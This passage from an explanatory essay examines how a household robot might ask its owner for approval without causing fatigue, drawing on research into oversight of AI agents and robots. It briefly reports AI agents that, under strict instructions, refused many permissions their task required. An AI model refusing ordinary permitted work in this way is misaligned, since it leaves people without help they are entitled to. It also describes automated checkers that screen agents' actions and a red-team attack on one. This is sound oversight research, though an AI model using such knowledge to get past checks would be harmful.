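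A listed hazard, such as a candle next to a gas flame, matches a rule, so it goes to the top of the ranking. An unlisted hazard matches no rule, so the robot can rank it only by novelty (how much the situation differs from earlier ones) and uncertainty (how unsure the robot is about what to do). The swollen battery is novel because it matches nothing in the object catalogue, but the new pan is novel too. The desk lamp with its cord around the pitcher may rank low on both counts, because the robot has lifted many lamps and expects no difficulty with this one.

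How well the robot ranks also changes the best budget. This table keeps r at 80%, 60% and 20% as before and varies only h:

| How well the robot ranks hazards | h at 0.5, 5 and 30 questions a day | Hazards caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well | 50%, 90%, 99% | 40%, 54%, 20% |
| Poorly | 10%, 30%, 90% | 8%, 18%, 18% |
| No better than chance | 0.5%, 5%, 30% | 0.4%, 3%, 6% |

In the bottom row, the robot picks at random which of its 100 daily decisions to ask about. Asking 30 times a day is then the best of the three settings, even though the owner gets most of the answers wrong. It still catches only 6% of hazards. A tight budget helps a robot that can already tell roughly which situations are dangerous, and a robot is least able to do that with unlisted hazards.

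Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, developed one of the clearest rules for a robot on a budget. Their robot learns a task from human demonstrations and can hand over the controls to a person when it needs help. The rule works like this:

1. The user chooses a budget α, the share of time steps at which the robot should ask. In the experiments it was 1%.
2. Several copies of the control model, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations, propose the next movement. The more their proposals differ, the higher the novelty.
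3. Another model estimates the robot's chance of completing the task from its current position. The risk is 1 minus that estimate.
4. The program looks back at the states the robot has already been in and sets a threshold for novelty that a share α of them exceed. It does the same for risk. With 10,000 past states and a 1% budget, each threshold is at about the 100th highest value.
5. The robot asks for help if either novelty or risk is above its threshold.

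The risk estimate is reliable only in situations that resemble the training data, so in a novel situation the robot asks even if the estimated risk is low. This approach suits unlisted hazards, because a robot shouldn't rely on a low risk estimate for an object it has never seen.

The budget is a target, not a strict cap. The novelty and risk thresholds each use the whole 1%, so together they can lead to nearly twice as many requests. In a simulated task where the robot threaded a ring over a peg, it asked because of novelty at 1.15% of steps and because of risk at 0.79%, for a total of 1.94%.

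The novelty and risk signals were both useful. When the trained robot could ask for help, the version with both signals completed the task in all 20 attempts, compared with 12 for the version without the novelty signal and 18 for the version without the risk signal. When the robots had to work alone, the version with both signals succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts, and each version missing a signal succeeded in 49.

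Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to look after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. The budgeted robots asked for help an average of 7.9 times per session, compared with 10.0 and 22.1 for two earlier methods. They also completed more tasks (9.2, compared with 5.1 and 3.0), and the people looking after them found more pairs of cards.

The test provides little evidence about ignored questions or careless approval, though, because participants were instructed to stop playing whenever a robot asked and had to steer the robot themselves, which required looking.

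"Risk" in this system also means only the risk that the robot will fail at its task, so during an easy job like shelving a battery, only novelty could trigger a question. The thresholds come from past experience, so the number of questions can jump when the surroundings change. After a house move, nearly everything would look novel until the robot had updated its thresholds, and under a strict cap it might run out of questions early in the day.

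### Can a robot ever stop asking?

Many designers hope that a robot will ask less as it learns. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies mathematically when asking less is safe. The paper uses "catastrophe" to mean any harm that nobody can repair.

In the model, a learner faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances across all steps. *Regret* is the mentor's overall chance minus the learner's. If regret is close to 1, the mentor would almost certainly avoid catastrophe and the learner almost certainly would not.

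The negative result covers every learner that asks questions on a share of steps that shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. In the worst case, such a learner's expected regret approaches 1, which means it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. To avoid this, a learner must keep asking at a steady rate.

The proof builds a world with a great many kinds of situation. In each kind, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one kind reveals nothing about the others. Here is an example with numbers:

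- The learner takes a million steps, which would be about 27 years for a robot that makes 100 decisions a day. It asks 1,000 questions.
- There are about 31,600 kinds of situation, so it never gets to ask about roughly 97% of them.
- It has to guess in those and is wrong half the time, which makes about 484,000 wrong actions.
- Each wrong action leads to catastrophe with a probability of only about 1 in 126,000 on average.

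Because there are so many tiny risks, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about e^(−3.8), or 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor.

Real kitchens are more regular than this. Someone who learns that a candle shouldn't go above the oven has also learned something about a plastic bag. Plaut and colleagues show that both the regret and the share of steps with a question can shrink to zero if the world is regular enough. Their conditions are roughly these:

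- **Similar situations call for similar actions.** If the learner copies what the mentor did in a similar situation, the extra danger is at most proportional to how different the two situations are. They call this *local generalisation*.
- **The mentor follows a rule from a known, limited set of rules.** One measure of how rich such a set is, its *VC dimension*, is the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "safe below a certain temperature" it is 1, since no such rule can call a hot shelf safe and a cooler one unsafe. The VC dimension must be finite.
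- **The situations aren't too concentrated.** No small group of situations may come up far more often than its size would suggest. The learner can do without this condition if the set of rules has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows an opponent to choose each situation after seeing what happened before.

The algorithm mostly follows the rules that best fit the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and it always asks when the situation is too far from any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the algorithm is about to take. This distance check resembles the novelty signal in ThriftyDAgger, but it comes with a proof.

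The proof guarantees only very slow progress. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the upper bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. With one number, the bound halves when there are 64 times as many steps. With ten numbers, halving it takes about four trillion times as many steps, and describing a kitchen surely takes more than ten numbers. This is a worst-case bound, so a real robot might learn much faster.

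In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) improved the bound on questions and extended the result. With ten numbers, the new bound halves after about four million times as many steps. That is still far too slow to be practical, but it is a millionfold improvement. The extension matters more for a household robot. The earlier learner only had to avoid catastrophe, which a robot could do by never touching anything, if its mentor did the same. The new learner must also do its job nearly as well as the mentor, in a world that nobody can reset and where some mistakes are permanent.

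The learner is also compared with a mentor who starts from the same place and then acts independently. Some earlier researchers judged a learner only by how well it acted from its current situation, so a robot that had burned down the kitchen could still score perfectly if it behaved well afterwards.

Both papers assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy, giving the same answer to the same situation no matter how many questions came before. In this section's notation, r doesn't depend on q. An owner who would have refused the warm shelf in the first week but approves it in the tenth violates this assumption. The learner will then reuse her careless answer about one battery for every similar packet, because the assumption that similar situations call for similar actions gives it no reason to ask again.

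The mentor in these papers also chooses the action herself, which takes more thought than pressing yes to a suggestion. If she always tells the robot to use the nearest free shelf, she does have a fixed policy, but that policy puts the battery above the oven, and the guarantee only makes the robot about as safe as her policy.

A robot of this kind asks most in its early days, when almost everything is unfamiliar, and nearly all of those questions will be about harmless things. The owner may get into the habit of answering quickly and still have it years later, when the robot asks about something dangerous. Or her attention may recover as the questions become rare, so that she thinks about an unexpected one before answering. The proofs can't show which will happen, because they assume a mentor who never changes.

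## Asking fewer and better questions

A budget cuts the number of questions without improving the ones that remain. Designers can also change what the robot asks, how the question looks, and what the robot does if nobody answers. In the last section's notation, some of these changes raise r, the chance that the owner judges a dangerous action correctly. Others remove questions about harmless actions but may also lower h, the robot's hit rate. Better calibrated planners ask fewer needless questions, and hospitals have cut their alarms substantially, but neither result shows that people respond more carefully to the questions or alarms that remain.

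Hardly anyone has tested the remedies below with a household robot. Most of the evidence comes from software prompts and visual search.

### Approving a whole plan

The robot can show its owner the whole plan before it starts instead of asking at each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists this among the ways designers of AI agents try to reduce fatigue. In the kitchen, the robot could replace a dozen questions with one, such as "May I throw out the scraps, put the pans under the sink and put small items on the shelf above the oven?"

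According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This doesn't prove that they read plans more closely, since many rejections may be a matter of taste, and rejecting a plan before work starts is an easy way to revise it.

A plan also contains many steps, and an objection to any of them is enough to reject it. Suppose a user has a 3% chance of objecting to each step, exactly as with single requests, and the plan has 16 steps. If the objections are independent, the chance that she rejects the plan is:

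1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 39%

Anthropic doesn't report how many steps the plans had, so this may not be the explanation, but it could account for the whole gap without any extra care. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in some of the plans, as Anthropic did with single commands.

Plans also leave out detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a low-level error in carrying it out. Someone could approve "Put small items on the shelf" without knowing that one of the items is a swollen battery, and if the battery is under a tea towel when the robot makes the plan, reading the plan carefully won't reveal it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures beforehand, so somebody has to assess them while the agent works.

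If the robot treats the owner's approval of a plan as covering whatever it finds later, that approval works like a very broad "always allow". If it stops for anything the plan didn't mention, it still asks her about the battery, alongside fewer other questions.

The robot could also group questions by saving them for one list in the evening. In the example household, which gets five safety questions a day, about one list in 22 would include a danger, compared with one question in 112. Each question would still need its own answer, because a single yes to the list would approve all five. The robot would also need somewhere safe to leave the objects until the evening.

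### Rules set in advance

An owner could settle many questions in advance by writing rules. Yan tested this in August 2026 with the third group in her experiment, 35 people who set rules for an AI assistant before its simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and opening private information.

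The rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the assistant's unrequested activity than the people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group whose routine actions a model had already allowed, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Most of the actions that got through had passed in front of the user:

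| Rule that applied | Unrequested actions | Went ahead | Stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

Users had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Every action involving private information was unrequested, so choosing "never" for those actions would have blocked nothing they had requested, but only 10 of the 35 users did so. They couldn't have known beforehand that all of these actions would be unrequested, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

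The rules didn't clearly save time either. People who used them averaged 129 seconds, including set-up, compared with 142 for people who approved every action, and the difference could be due to chance. Yan later added some people to the rules group without randomising them, but the gap was similar in the original random sample, at 25.0 points.

Rules about objects are a poor defence against unlisted hazards. "Never put batteries near heat" doesn't help if the robot doesn't recognise the packet as a battery. A rule about a place, such as "never put anything above the oven", would keep the packet off the shelf however the robot identified it, but the owner would also lose the shelf for tea tins.

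Yan suggests that a system could notice repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. In a home, the rule might let the robot throw out cut lemons. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may come from fatigue or pressure to finish rather than preference. A robot that drafts rules from forty hurried answers may propose one the owner never intended, and she may approve that too without reading it.

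### A second model for routine cases

A second AI model can settle the easy questions and leave the rest to the owner. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe an "approval gate" that works in this order:

1. It blocks any action that matches a list of forbidden ones.
2. It allows low-risk actions.
3. It sends everything else to a person.

One design proposal would classify actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it. It includes no measurement of the effect on people's answers.

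Anthropic's checker, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, does something similar. After a block, Claude Code looks for another way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking for manual approval.

Suppose such a checker reviews every safety question the example robot wants to ask. It forwards 89% of the questions about real dangers and 10% of the harmless ones to the owner, and settles the rest itself. The owner then gets about one question every two days instead of five a day, and about one in 13 of those concerns a real danger. The 10% figure is invented, and the 89% figure may not apply to kitchens.

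Using the last section's illustrative values for r, 60% at five questions a day and 80% at half a question, the results are:

| Dangers the checker passes on | Hazards the household catches |
| --- | --- |
| No checker | 90% × 60% = 54% |
| 89% | 90% × 89% × 80% ≈ 64% |
| 75% | 90% × 75% × 80% = 54% |
| 30% | 90% × 30% × 80% ≈ 22% |

The checker helps only if it recognises more than three quarters of the dangers the robot was going to ask about. That may be realistic for listed hazards. With an unlisted hazard, the two models may well share a blind spot, especially if they learned from similar text and pictures. They may also be looking at the same photo, which doesn't show that the shelf is warm. The robot is unsure about the packet, but if the checker confidently mistakes it for a sachet of soup, the owner will never see the question.

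Sending only the uncertain cases to a person doesn't solve this. Yan built a separate program that sorts software tools by what they can do, and simulated "never" rules for it to enforce. It failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Referring low-confidence cases to a person raised needless interruptions from 4% to 7% but lowered the failure rate only to 11%, because most of the dangerous errors were made with high confidence.

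Stricter instructions can also make an agent too cautious. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested AI agents that answer permission pop-ups on phones. When told to work through a checklist and deny anything not strictly necessary, the agents granted almost no unneeded permissions, but they also refused many that the task required. A household robot with such a checker might similarly refuse ordinary chores, such as putting the plates away.

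Better information seems more promising. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's checker with artificial examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The share of attacks the checker missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, it caught about half of those it had previously missed. In a kitchen, a temperature reading from the shelf would be more useful than a second opinion on the same photo.

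A manufacturer could also let the checker settle a question only when the robot has handled both the object and the place many times. The checker could then settle the question about the lemon but not the one about the packet. It also couldn't settle the one about the new pan, so the owner would still get some needless questions.

### Keeping safety questions apart

Routine messages can weaken people's response to a warning they have never seen before. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, people had to click "continue" on a notice that reported their score. Each person also got one different message, either after the first picture or in place of the fifteenth notice. For most, it was a simulated browser security warning. Two of the four warnings looked much like the routine notice.

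The percentages here follow from the odds in their statistical model:

| Warning | Similar to the routine notice? | Clicked through, seen first | Clicked through, after 14 notices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share your location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | No | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |

The rise for the extension warning was barely significant, and the fall for the spreadsheet could be due to chance. To check whether people were just tired, the team showed other participants a picture of a yellow duck. They reacted to it no faster after 14 notices than at the start, so general tiredness or haste doesn't seem to explain the results.

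The warnings differed in more than appearance. Somebody sorting pictures has little reason to open a spreadsheet, so people may have refused because of the request itself. A later paper, also called *The Fog of Warnings*, supports the basic point with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. The carry-over was smaller when the warning looked different or required a different response.

A household robot could therefore give its safety questions their own colour, sound and opening words, and require a response other than the usual tap. Safety questions should also have a separate budget, so that three questions about mugs can't use up the day's allowance. In the last section's example, asking three preference questions a day cut the share of hazards caught by eight percentage points. Completely separating the two kinds of question would recover that loss.

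The robot has to sort its questions correctly. If it doesn't know that the packet is dangerous, it may treat "Where do you keep this?" as a question about storage. The question about the battery then arrives among the questions about mugs, where the owner has learned that no answer matters much, and she may take even less care than with the single grey box. The robot can avoid this by sending questions about every unfamiliar object to the safety channel, but then the question about the new pan goes there as well. If this happens often, the owner will come to treat the safety channel as she treated the grey box.

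### Warnings that change their appearance

Varying a warning's appearance can also slow habituation to it. The abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* describes a sharp drop in activity in the brain's visual areas after only the second exposure to a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) criticises earlier research for measuring habituation at one moment, although it develops over time. Their own work included a week-long experiment. BYU Marriott's *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), an announcement from the team's business school, reports that slight changes in appearance led people to heed warnings 20 percent more of the time.

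Varying how questions look should help an owner whose attention has dulled. But an owner who approves quickly because nearly every question is harmless has no reason to change, since a question in a new colour is no more likely to concern a danger. Constant changes could also make the safety questions harder to recognise. The robot could use the same sound for every safety question and vary only the layout, but nobody seems to have tested that combination.

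### Saying what is unusual

Hossain and colleagues compared four displays, with 20 people using each. Every display kept what the one above it showed, and the last two contained the same facts:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Its exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
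| The user's instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from stating the consequence is uncertain. After adjustment, the estimated drop in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a range from a 19.7-point drop to a 3.8-point rise. The experiment also can't show whether people would still read the statement after a hundred harmless requests.

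A robot that has to ask about the packet doesn't know that it may catch fire, but it can report what it has noticed: "I don't recognise this puffy packet, and I can't tell what is inside. The shelf above the oven is warm." Hossain's display likewise described the effect of an action without calling it a violation, and left the judgement to the reader.

The robot still has to pick the right facts. Hossain's software found them partly by comparing each action with the user's instructions. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 30 without that comparison. The owner has given no instructions about puffy packets for the robot to compare its action with. If it mentions the packet's colour but not the heat, a detailed question may reassure her more than a vague one. Hossain's team warn that people may trust a confident summary even when it is wrong, and they want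 missing evidence shown as missing.

Salerno's team suggest that a permission request should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake. In the battery example, the robot might say "you can move it later", but moving the packet would not undo a fire.

The designer can also replace a yes-or-no question with a choice between options. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people picked the item that most resembled a rare target, instead of saying whether the target was present. The tendency to miss rare targets disappeared. It returned when other researchers added a second step that asked whether the chosen item was a target.

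The first version is useless at an airport, where staff would have to open every bag, but it is workable in a home. In the evening, the robot could show the owner photos of five items, ask which one she would least like to keep somewhere warm, and leave that item out without asking anything more. On most evenings, the drawback would be a tin left on the worktop. However, the question has to name the right property, and people may not put up with comparing five items every night. Choosing between the shelf, the drawer and the worktop takes less effort, but she could still tap the first option every time.

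### Planted test questions

Airports make rare threats seem more common through *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners are told immediately when they have spotted a planted image. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that the method raises the number of threats screeners see, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance. In some programmes, screeners whose monthly results are too low must take more training.

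*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports laboratory evidence that planted targets also improve the search for real ones. Students looked for rare letters among similar shapes. Mixed in were extra trials that always contained a target, and after each of these the students learned where it was. In one experiment, detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The gain seems to have come more from the impression that targets were common than from the feedback.

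The first experiment included one planted trial for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, the example owner would get one test question a day, so careful reading would catch an apparent danger about once a day. About one in six of the questions she saw would appear to concern a danger, compared with one in 112 without tests.

The benefit was narrow. When students searched for two letters but the planted trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. A manufacturer can only stage dangers it has thought of, so an owner who has practised on candles and drain cleaner may look for those and still approve the packet. Tests might do better if they taught her to check for something general, such as heat. In an earlier experiment, planted images of weapons did help even when they differed from the real targets, but all the weapons were guns or knives.

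The tests could also make the owner trust the robot less. Screeners are tested as part of their job, whereas she bought the robot to save herself work. If it pretends to be about to do something dangerous, she may decide that it is badly made, or feel tricked when it reveals the test. She may also mistake a real danger for another test and press yes to dismiss the question. The manufacturer would have to get her consent before any testing, and the robot must never carry out the staged action, whatever she answers.

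One test a month would be easier to accept but much less effective. Over 30 days, the owner would see about 151 questions, including one staged danger and an average of 1.3 real ones, so roughly one question in 65 would involve a danger, staged or real.

### Acting without asking

Many questions are unnecessary because the robot could do something harmless instead. It doesn't have to ask whether to throw out half a lemon if it can put the lemon in the fridge. It can put the new pan under the sink, and the owner can move it if she wants it elsewhere.

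Taking a harmless action instead of asking cuts the number of questions without requiring the robot to ignore anything it noticed. Suppose harmless actions replaced nine in ten of the example robot's safety questions, and the remaining tenth included all the dangers it had noticed. The owner would answer about one question every two days, and the household would catch 90% × 80% = 72% of the hazards, compared with 54%. No experiment has measured the effect in homes, and the assumption about the remaining tenth is optimistic.

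The word "reversible" can mislead. Putting a packet on a shelf looks easy to undo, so a robot that considers only the movement would put the battery above the oven without asking. When the robot doesn't recognise an object, it should choose the action that changes least, which is usually to leave the object where it was. The worktop may stay cluttered, and an owner who finds five objects left there every evening may tell the robot to be less cautious.

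Another option is to slow down. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. The owner doesn't have to tap to approve the action, but if she is watching a film, she will miss a countdown about a battery as easily as one about a lemon. The robot can instead leave the uncertain item until the end of the job, when she may come into the kitchen anyway. But if a pan is already smoking, waiting is dangerous, so the robot should turn off the heat first and ask afterwards.

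### The kitchen on Sunday evening

The remedies work best together. For example, the robot shows the owner a plan for the worktop before she sits down, and she changes where the pans go. It puts the half lemon in the fridge without asking and saves a question about two mugs for the evening list.

The robot finds the foil packet, which wasn't in the plan, under a tea towel. Because the robot doesn't recognise it, the second model isn't allowed to decide what to do with it. The robot leaves the packet where it is and clears the space around it. This also avoids the risk of squeezing a swollen battery in the gripper, which the original question about the shelf came too late to prevent.

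Then her phone plays the sound reserved for safety questions. The robot reports that it has found a puffy packet it can't identify and has left it on the worktop, away from the oven. She can choose "leave it there" or "I'll come and look". The warm shelf isn't an option, so she can't send the packet there with a careless tap. If she doesn't answer, or if she switched the questions off last month, the packet stays on the worktop.

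All of this depends on the robot noticing that the packet is unfamiliar. If it mistakes the packet for soup, it has no reason to ask or hold back before putting it on a free shelf. The owner's best protection would then be an earlier rule, made for whatever reason, against putting anything above the oven.
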